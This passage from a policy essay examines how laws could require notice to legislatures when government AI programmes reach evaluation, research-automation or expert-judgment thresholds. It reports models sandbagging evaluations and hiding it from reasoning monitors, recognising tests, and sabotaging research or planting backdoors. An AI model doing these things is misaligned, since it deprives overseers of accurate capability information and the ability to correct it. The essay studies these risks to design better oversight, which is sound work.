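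The statute also has to deal with tests that run late. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law would let a company release its model if the government evaluator missed the deadline, so the rule would be only as strict as the evaluator's staffing allowed. Under a notice statute, an overdue test should instead trigger a notice that the program has not finished testing. This notice would be separate from a report of a crossing, and committees could respond by asking when the results will arrive. Such notices might be fairly common. Some outside testers told Axios that they are getting far less time with new models, and computing costs are also limiting their work.

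### Why a low score needs more support than a high one

A model that breaks into a well-defended browser without cheating or help clearly has that ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the testers gave up too soon. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more.

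If the specialists had stopped Astra's attack on the browser after 24 hours, they would have recorded a failure, but it succeeded within five more hours. The scoring rule can also change the result. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack exercises, Astra solved nine at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. If the threshold were 75%, counting exercises solved at least once would trigger notice, but using the average success rate wouldn't. Counting exercises solved at least once makes more sense for a notice statute, since a real attacker can usually keep trying.

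A statute could require testers to give the model at least the tools, computing power and time that the program gives it in its ordinary work. This would be better than setting a minimum running time and number of attempts, because those figures would soon be out of date. Officials who wanted a low score would have to deprive their own engineers of the same resources. A program could still do its ordinary work with modest tools and save the powerful ones for a few secret operations, so an inspector would have to check for that.

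Drafters also need to allow for chance. If a model's true ability is exactly at the 36.4% line for TroubleshootingBench, the standard error of its score on the 156 questions is the square root of 0.364 × 0.636 / 156, or about 3.9 percentage points. The model would score below 29% about one time in 40 by chance. If the legislature wants to miss no more than that share of models at the line, it should require notice at scores of about 29% or higher. The margin should probably be wider, because three questions share each procedure and a model that misunderstands one procedure may get all three wrong. On a set of ten tasks, one lucky or unlucky result changes the share solved by ten points, so small sets are a weak basis for a legal duty.

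Models can also lower their own evaluation scores. According to Transformer, references to being evaluated appeared much more often in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, which led the testing company Apollo Research to put less weight on its own results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. Such experiments are evidence of what the model can do, and OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

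A model wouldn't have to underperform by much to prevent a notice. If a model able to score 50% on TroubleshootingBench deliberately missed a third of the questions it could answer, it would score about 33% and fall below the notification threshold.

Testers have often relied on a model's written reasoning to notice this kind of behavior, but that method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit before deployment.

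No statute can fully solve this, but some rules would help. A statute could require a program to explain in writing any test on which a new model does worse than a weaker predecessor, and to report any ability its staff have seen in daily work, even if the model failed to show it in a test. Outside testers can add tasks that the program's staff haven't seen, and they have less reason to want a low score, as long as they don't answer to the program's superiors. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's own AI testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. When inside and outside testers disagree, as OpenAI and Irregular partly did about well-defended targets, the higher result should decide whether notice is due.

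### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark can stop being informative within months. OpenAI's September system card was the first to include SRE-Bench, a cyber test in which models must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. With four attempts at each task, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% and Astra solved 99.2%. If a drafter had seen Sol's score in June and set a notification trigger at 90%, expecting years of warning, Astra would have passed it in less than three months.

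OpenAI has retired the two tests it used to identify High cyber capability because they were too easy for newer models, and it is considering retiring TroubleshootingBench.

A saturated test can still show when a model first crosses the threshold, but it is much less useful afterwards because scores can't rise above 100%. If the statute requires another notice whenever the score doubles, a program whose model already scores above 50% will never have to send one. A low threshold on an easy test also produces false alarms as ordinary models improve, so the legislature would receive uninformative notices about every model.

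Programs should replace tests before they saturate, but should not be able to use the change to escape the trigger. A program that proposes a new test could be required to run the same model on the old and new tests and send the committees both scores. The new threshold should be set before anyone tests the next model. OpenAI's experience suggests that setting it will be hard. For its new tests of whether a model could help experts design novel biological threats, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and still describes the thresholds as preliminary.

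New tasks are also useful because a model may have seen the old ones in training. OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Its new biology tests use unpublished experimental results. The next model's training data may include these tasks too, so a state program would need a regular budget for writing more.

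Models can find hints about the answers even when a test's tasks are unpublished. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, each question had five candidates and only one correct choice. The testers hadn't told the model that only one was correct, but some early versions inferred this from the name of a variable in the test software. A cleared outsider should therefore check the test itself as well as the results.

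### How evaluations compare with compute

An evaluation can be a fairly objective trigger, but only if the statute specifies in advance the model version, passing score, tools, number of attempts and treatment of refusals. Two teams following the same rules would usually agree on whether a model had passed, but they would agree much less often on whether it had "demonstrated" a capability. Training compute needs fewer rules and leaves less room for dispute. Evaluations are a much more valid measure of dangerous capability, although a score on laboratory questions is still only indirect evidence that a model could help with a real attack.

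When a program trains its own model, evaluation results are easier to manipulate than compute figures, because the program can easily understate the model's capabilities by testing it poorly. Fixed schedules, tests with the program's everyday tools, and outside testers would make this considerably harder, but models that deliberately underperform remain an open problem. Evaluations have an advantage over compute when an agency adapts a commercial model, because testers can examine whatever model the agency holds without knowing who trained it or how much compute the training took.

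Evaluations are also slower, because testers must wait for a finished model and then need days or weeks to test it. If they test each model before internal use and at least every 90 days afterward, a legislature could expect to hear of most new models within a few weeks of completion, and of later gains within about four months.

These tests detect only the dangers their designers chose to look for. The defense laboratory could run every cyber and biology test on its model without anyone learning that the model now does most of the research its engineers used to do.

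## The degree of AI research automation as a trigger

A trigger based on AI research automation would cover that laboratory, because its officials would have to report how much of the research AI does or how much faster the research has become. Legislators probably have more reason to care about this trigger than any other, because research automation affects how soon a program reaches every later threshold.

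Suppose a program takes 12 months to build its first model, and each model cuts the time needed to build the next by a third. The second model takes eight months and the third a little over five. A committee would see one new model in the first year, one in the second, and four in the first nine months of the third. A shortage of chips would probably break this pattern eventually, but by then any test score Congress chose as a trigger in the first year might be out of date.

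Experts and companies take the possibility seriously. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, presents the findings of a July 2025 workshop. One finding was that increasingly automated AI research is a potential source of major strategic surprise, though participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were. In a later statement reproduced by Clark, senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI warn of a real risk that capabilities will develop faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

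### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The share of code that AI writes is the figure companies publish most readily. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

The share of research tasks that AI does is a broader measure, because research also includes choosing ideas, designing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

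The speed-up factor can stay low when the other two figures are high, because the work that AI doesn't do still takes as long as before.

Finally, people may no longer understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, and an Anthropic employee who sometimes realizes "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They also cite a randomized experiment in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and on average didn't make them much faster.

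The engineers at the defense laboratory might read everything the model produced for the first few months and then stop. The model's share of the code and tasks would hardly change, but nobody would understand the research anymore.

### How much faster the research goes

If AI makes work that originally took a share *p* of research time *s* times faster, research as a whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding takes 30% of research time and becomes 10 times faster, research takes 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the original time, so it is about 1.4 times faster. If work that takes 90% of research time becomes 10 times faster, research takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it is about 5.3 times faster.

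| Share of the original work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research much. If coding used to take 30% of research time and AI now writes three-quarters of the code, AI has sped up 22.5% of the work. Even if it does that part 10 times faster, research as a whole is only about 1.25 times faster.

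The slow parts can also limit how much extra code is useful. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. If coding took half of the researchers' time, the limit is double the original output, because they can at most double the time they spend on the other work. A program whose code output had grown eightfold would either have a looser bottleneck than this or be writing a lot of code that didn't help its research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

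The bottom rows of the table show a problem with any trigger based on the share of tasks done by AI. If AI is 100 times faster, raising its share of the work from 90% to 99% increases the speed-up from about 9 times to about 50 times. On a chart of tasks done by AI, this change in share would look small.

### What a government program could log

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies. Applying them to a classified laboratory is an inference, but a government program could probably collect about a third of them automatically from records it already keeps or could easily start keeping.

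| Metric | Could a program log it automatically? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How compute divides between training, experiments and internal AI agents | Yes, from the cluster's job records | Someone has to classify the jobs |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Yes, from the accounts | It also rises with any large training run |
| What AI agents may do without human approval | Yes, from access controls | Staff may approve requests without reading them |
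| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Yes for the number, from personnel records | The number can stay high until automation is almost complete |
| How researchers spend their time | Yes, with tracking software | Software misses thinking done away from a screen |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert the research | Partly, by monitoring the agents | Models may hide what they do |
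| Defects in AI-generated work | Partly, from error reports | Reviewers don't find every defect |
| Gains in compute efficiency | Partly, from training records | It is hard to tell which gains came from AI |
| Scores on tests of AI research ability | Partly, on a fixed schedule | Most tests cover software engineering |
| Scores on tests for misaligned behavior | Partly, on a fixed schedule | Models may recognize the test |
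| Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage | No, someone has to design the attacks | The test setting may be unrealistic |
| AI-only, human-only and mixed teams on the same tasks | No, this needs an experiment | Results depend on which people take part |
| AI's role in major decisions | No, but sign-off forms could ask about it | Staff may understate it |
| Researchers' own views of their productivity | No, this needs a survey | People misjudge their own speed |

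Chan and colleagues define the capital share of spending as the cost of compute for research divided by all research spending. A laboratory that spends $300 million on compute and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute budget for one large training run, the share rises to 86% without any automation. A government program that uses a national laboratory's existing supercomputer, or free computing credits from a company, might record almost no compute costs, so a statute would have to require the program to enter this compute at market price.

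The share of compute used by internal AI agents is probably more useful. If their share of a cluster rose from 5% in January to 30% in June, the program clearly gave them much more to do, although the figures don't show how much of it was research. Companies treat this information as highly sensitive because competitors could learn from it how they work. A cleared inspector could get it from the same job logs that would support a training-compute trigger.

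Time-tracking software could show researchers moving from writing code and designing experiments to prompting and reviewing AI systems. Chan and colleagues expect company staff to object on privacy grounds. Such objections might be weaker in a classified facility, where the agency already monitors what people do on its computers.

Subversion incidents include sabotaged experiments, hidden backdoors in code and manipulated test results. More incidents would suggest that the program needs more oversight, but the number could also fall because models had become better at avoiding detection. The committees should hear about these incidents, but their number would be a poor measure of automation.

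For governments, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting of four of the metrics: the division of compute, the capital share, subversion incidents and AI's role in major decisions. They warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. Tests of research ability might give earlier warning, but predicting real automation from them is imprecise, and Kinniment and colleagues found that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Chan and colleagues also expect that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Officials who wanted to avoid a committee's questions would have a similar reason to understate it.

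### Testing whether people still understand the research

A legislature could not learn from these logs whether the engineers understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this with comprehension audits. Independent auditors working inside the company choose an important piece of work, such as a new training method or a completed experiment, and study it. They then question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI help.

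The contributors need to deeply understand the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and to know the findings well. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does any better than the industry can. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team understands each key aspect.

Under the proposed audits, a team that failed would have to stop developing that piece of work, and any release that depends on it, until it had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's authority to release models and require it to withdraw affected releases. The case for the audits rests partly on the paper's analysis of leading open-source AI projects, where code output has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. This is indirect evidence about secret laboratories.

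A notice statute could adopt the examination without the duty to stop. Auditors might examine 20 randomly chosen pieces of work each quarter and notify the committees if the responsible staff couldn't explain several of them. If staff couldn't explain 15% of all the work, a sample of 20 would include at least one failure about 96% of the time. But a single failure would be too sensitive a trigger, because about a third of samples would include at least one even if staff could explain 98% of the work. The notice could give the grades without describing the secret research.

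Audits would also address a weakness in Foushee's clause on self-enhancing systems, which a director could satisfy by authorizing versions that nobody understood. However, audits wouldn't measure the pace of research, and a small team could understand its work perfectly while moving five times as fast as the legislature expected.

### Where companies have drawn the line

Three leading companies have thresholds for research automation in their safety policies, and each measures something different. Chan and colleagues quote the version of Anthropic's threshold in force early in 2026, which covered compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic changed it in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the new version, which is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from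 before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Progress between 2018 and 2024 was presumably uneven, so this rate is harder to double than the average rate used in the earlier version.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if its impact equals giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. As of March 2026, Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. The word "significantly" leaves Google DeepMind more discretion than Anthropic's factor of two leaves Anthropic.

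AI would probably reach OpenAI's level before Anthropic's. Cotra assumes that researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments matter about equally, so that progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor. If an assistant doubled each researcher's output, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. Hardware would keep growing at its old rate, so overall capabilities would improve only about 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast, well short of Anthropic's doubling.

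Companies have also been reluctant to tie their thresholds to logged data. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but Bodkin and colleagues found that neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits.

### Anthropic in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic has since applied its threshold to itself, with an outside evaluator, METR, reading its internal data. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

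In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from one leading indicator in the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

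METR then published its own assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made it. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time evaluators inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

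The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz notes that the estimate had been about 1.7 before METR counted recent internal models. Outsiders who looked only at released models would therefore have seen less acceleration, and a secret state program might not release any models.

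METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and called that judgment substantially uncertain. If this means 80% of the extra speed, then at twice its old pace, Anthropic would have been moving at 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI would have sped up research by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. A statute requiring notice when the pace doubled would apply, but one requiring notice when AI itself made research twice as fast would not.

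Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculates a third figure from the same doubling. Part of the progress comes from training compute, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the total. Under the square-root assumption, that takes four to nine times as much research labor. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current increase in researchers' effective speed at perhaps 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. If a drafter wrote only "speed-up of more than 2", officials would have to choose between 1.7, 2 and 10.

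Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Cotra, the redactions covered METR's reasons for thinking that AI was behind most of the continuing acceleration.

Anthropic's position changed within about a week. In an amended filing for its stock market listing, it had warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but that this was uncertain. In a second amendment the next day, it determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner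 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that the system card and the second amendment can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company expects its research to go.

### Observed and expected are different triggers

A statute could use any of several wordings for the same doubling, and at Anthropic they would have required notice months apart.

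| Wording | When Anthropic's case would have met it |
|---|---|
| It is plausible that the pace has doubled | August, going by the private risk report |
| The best estimate is that the pace has roughly doubled | November 5 at the latest, going by METR's assessment |
| The program expects the pace to double | November 10, going by Anthropic's filing |
| The program has observed the doubling in a current model | Not by November 9, going by the system card |

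Five days after outsiders estimated that Anthropic's pace had already roughly doubled, the company announced that it expected to meet the threshold. This order is surprising, because an expectation should come before an observation. An "expected" trigger gives early warning only if someone has to write down a forecast. A state program has no investors to warn, so nothing like a stock market filing would prompt it to announce its expectations.

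The statute could therefore require officials to estimate the probability that the program's pace will double within the next year. They would do this on fixed dates, for example every quarter, and would have to notify the committees if the probability was above, say, 25%. Officials could forecast honestly and still fail to predict the doubling, because even people who study the subject can easily get such forecasts wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.

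An "observed" trigger would catch that mistake, but slowly. Suppose the statute compares average progress over the past 12 months with the old rate, and the pace suddenly doubles. After six months, the average is only 1.5 times the old rate, because half of the period predates the change. It reaches twice the old rate after a full year. Setting the threshold at 1.5 times the old rate would cut the detection lag to six months but cause more false alarms.

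A notice statute should probably use both "observes" and "expects" and treat them as separate events. A forecast would trigger an early notice, which legislators could use to prepare questions and legislation. A measurement would trigger a second notice with better evidence. If the statute said "observes or expects", a single notice could cover both, and the committees might never learn when a forecast had come true.

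### Three objections

Critics can object that there is no agreed baseline. Companies have compared their progress with 2018 to 2024, with their fastest period before AI helped, and with what researchers could do in 2024. If an index rose by 10 points a year in one period and 15 in another, a current rate of 27 points a year is either 2.7 or 1.8 times the baseline. A drafter can specify one period in the statute, but a new government program has no earlier period to compare with. It would have to borrow a baseline from public models or use its first year, when AI might already have been doing much of the work. A baseline that late could make the program look slow even if it was moving very fast by other standards.

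Another objection is that automation is gradual, so the date on which it crosses any threshold is partly arbitrary. In a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one AI researcher said that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is a strong objection to a rule that stops research on a particular day, but a notice can come a month early without doing much harm.

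A statute could also set several levels, such as AI leading 25%, 50% and 75% of research tasks. Anthropic had passed 25% by August. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027, so a state program on the same path might send two or three notices in about a year. The levels should be closer together above 90%, because the speed-up rises steeply at the bottom of the table.

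Anthropic has already raised the third objection, that the evidence is too sensitive to share, with a legislature. The House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked the company for METR's full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 because the redacted information could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a case against publication doesn't rule out confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee, and asked for the report in confidence by December 11.

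Byrne's reply seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a state program because an agency has no market share to defend. A contractor does, so its contract should give the committees the right to see its research data. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for METR's full report too, by subpoena if necessary. If a legislature has to issue a subpoena after each notice, it has little more than the executive's conclusion to work with.

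Sending detailed evidence is still risky. Each additional copy increases the chance of a leak, and an adversary that learned how a program had automated its research might be able to reproduce the method. The notice could include the logged figures and the estimated pace, while members read the underlying records in a secure room.

### Research automation on the three tests

The speed-up factor is the measure closest to what legislators need to know, but it is probably too disputed to be the sole trigger. METR had access that few legislatures could expect, and its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods. Officials are much more likely to agree on the share of a cluster's compute that went to internal agents, or on whether an agent may start a training run without a person's approval. The share of tasks that AI leads falls in between, because people can disagree about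 who led a task.

A program could stay below the threshold by automating less, but it would lose the speed that made automation worthwhile. Underreporting would be much easier. Officials could relabel tasks from "AI leads" to "AI collaborates", or have a person approve every experiment without reading it. Job logs, random comprehension audits and fixed definitions would make this harder, though a determined agency could still understate its pace by choosing a favorable baseline.

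Some measures of research automation can be detected much sooner than others. A sensible trigger would use permissions and compute logs to start the first notice, and would require the program to include its best estimate of the speed-up factor. If the defense laboratory controlled its model's permissions by software, the records would show when engineers first let the model choose the next experiment without asking them. The committees could hear about this within two weeks, whereas a measured doubling of the laboratory's pace might take another year to appear.

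## Expert judgment inside the program as a trigger

Engineers at a defense laboratory would probably be the first to know that their model had taken over most of the research, because they would no longer be doing it themselves. A judgment trigger uses this knowledge by requiring notice once named people inside the program believe that a model has reached a level described in the statute, such as being able to replace an entry-level researcher, even if no test score or compute log confirms it.

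### Four ways to put a belief into a statute

An expert's belief leaves no record unless the law requires one, so its wording determines what reviewers such as an inspector general or committee staff could check a year later.

The simplest wording leaves the decision to one official. Gillibrand's S. 4656 ends its list of covered incidents with a catch-all for anything else that "the Secretary determines" should be reported promptly, for the sake of national security or the department's work. A reviewer can check whether and when the Secretary made a determination. If the Secretary made none, the reviewer has no record to examine, because the bill doesn't require one for a decision against notice. The bill is stricter about deploying high-consequence AI applications, for which a very senior official must determine "in writing" that the application meets a list of requirements. A notice clause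 could also require a written determination, whether the official decides for or against notice.

Contractors under the same bill must report behavior that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". A reviewer can reconstruct what the company's staff knew on a given day and judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it. The Secretary's guidance must include examples and factors for judging what is material, which the reviewer can apply to the case. But the bill doesn't specify how much the reasonable person knows about AI. A log might alarm someone who has trained large models but not a procurement lawyer, so a drafter should make the standard a reasonable researcher with experience of frontier models.

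A statute could instead require notice when a set number of experts agree, such as three of a panel's nine members. The reviewer can check who sat on the panel, what question they answered, and how and when each member voted. Nobody can prove that a "no" vote was insincere, but a signed ballot that contradicts the member's own project notes would be hard to explain.

With a scheduled survey of a larger group, notice is due if the result passes a fixed threshold. A reviewer can check the questions, the response rate and the arithmetic, but if the answers are anonymous, nobody is accountable for any of them. The statute also has to specify how to combine the answers. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic asked seven researchers about their experience with it. Six estimated how much it sped up their work: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The mean is 37.5% and the median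 is 25%, so a threshold of 30% would have required notice under the mean but not the median.

### What insiders see before the tests do

People who work with a model every day can notice an ability that nobody has written a test for. For example, an engineer might see that the model now abandons bad experiments earlier than the team would have. Evaluators might need months more to build tasks that measure this.

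Events at Anthropic give some evidence that insiders' beliefs precede outside measurements. In August, the company estimated in its public risk report that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. In September, as Brinsa reports, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, named this as his first concern, and called on the industry to slow down. METR's estimate that the company's pace had roughly doubled came out in November. A trigger based on the program head's beliefs might therefore have produced a notice about two months before METR's estimate.

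METR's estimate was itself based partly on opinion. Brinsa describes it as the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists employee surveys among the evidence those staff reviewed. If evaluators with that much access still had to rely on judgment, a state program will probably have to as well.

### How Anthropic has used staff surveys

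For several models, Anthropic has asked its staff whether the model could do a junior colleague's job, and used the answers to help decide whether the model had reached the threshold for automated research. None of the seven researchers asked about Sonnet 4.5 believed it could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. But even if one in five of all the company's researchers had believed this, a random sample of seven would have had a 21% chance of including none of them.

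Anthropic relied more on the survey in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company's tests could no longer rule out the next threshold for autonomous research, and that it went ahead on the basis of an employee survey. Mowshowitz thought the company's conclusion was right and other companies' systems were worse, but said the method relied on "vibes".

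This time, the key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found that one respondent had never directly answered it, and METR assumed that Anthropic would revise its risk report to make this clear. If three yes votes on a panel of nine trigger notice to the legislature, and two members vote yes while another leaves the question blank, the rule for counting blanks can decide whether the legislature is notified. Counting a blank as a yes would stop officials from avoiding notice by leaving a question unanswered.

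Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, and one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, according to the passage quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. In the same system card, Anthropic gave examples of where the model fell short of the company's own researchers. A statute should require examples like these too, because reviewers can check them later and can do very little with votes alone.

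The count went from none of seven to one of 18, but the questions differed, so these results don't show a trend. "Completely automate", "within three months" and "already" describe different levels of ability. A notice statute should keep the question's wording constant, and if the program wants to change it, the same people should answer both versions once.

Asking for a number instead of a yes or no creates other problems. The Mythos Preview card also reported that the model had made staff about four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* finds the meaning of this figure unclear. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would value having the model as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. If that were true, and if the rate of algorithmic progress grew with the square root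 of research labor, algorithms would be improving twice as fast. But an employee could have given the same answer while thinking only of how quickly a few coding tasks went.

In all these cases the company chose whom to ask, and it could continue without stricter safeguards if they said no. Officials who would rather not brief a committee could also choose whom to ask, and would avoid the briefing if the answer was no, so a statute might require the program to draw respondents at random from everyone who works with the model.

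### How often the experts are right

The best-known test of whether people can tell how much AI helps them is a METR trial from the first half of 2025, summarized in a February update (METR, 2026). Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026).

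That result is now old, and METR has had trouble replacing it. A second experiment, begun in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many of the keenest AI users declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others couldn't say how long a task took, because they had worked on something else while the AI ran.

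Experiments like this get harder to run as AI gets more useful, so a state program may have to ask staff instead. METR still considers self-reported speed-ups unreliable, but is optimistic that carefully chosen questions, combined with records of how people spend their time, could help. The trial suggests asking staff what they have seen rather than how much faster they feel. For example, "Did you choose any of last month's experiments yourself?" is much easier to answer correctly than "How much has AI sped you up?"

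Experts' recent forecasts have erred in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

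Todd had given that event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. An official who gave a dangerous capability similar odds would not have given notice under a rule that required it at 25%. The official would have given notice at a threshold of about 5%, which is the right threshold if a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. A low threshold can therefore make up for some of the experts' slowness.

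Their record over shorter periods looks better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters for a notice statute because cyber capability is one of the things legislators most want to hear about.

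Which people the law asks also matters. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, think AI could handle at least 80% of their present job by then. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the samples were 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now.

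Answers about what a model can do now should therefore depend less on who is asked than answers about what a model will do in the future. If the trigger is about the future, Todd's scores are a reason to ask insiders, though Anthropic's staff could still be wrong about 2030. The reasonable-person wording is also a problem, because a reasonable member of the public and a reasonable laboratory employee would often disagree about whether to expect a model to cross the threshold.

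### Nine experts and a vote

Suppose a panel of nine experts answers the same question every month. After a real crossing, each expert reports it with probability 0.6, because some haven't seen the evidence and some aren't convinced. Without a crossing, each reports one by mistake with probability 0.1. If they judge independently, the number of votes required for notice has a large effect:

| Votes required | Chance of notice after a real crossing | Chance of notice without one |
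|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Over 99% | 61% |
| 2 of 9 | Over 99% | 23% |
| 3 of 9 | 97% | 5% |
| 4 of 9 | 90% | 0.8% |
| 5 of 9 (a majority) | 73% | 0.1% |

A majority rule produces almost no false alarms but misses more than a quarter of real crossings. Requiring three yes votes catches nearly all of them but produces one false alarm in about 19 rounds of voting, or roughly one every year and a half.

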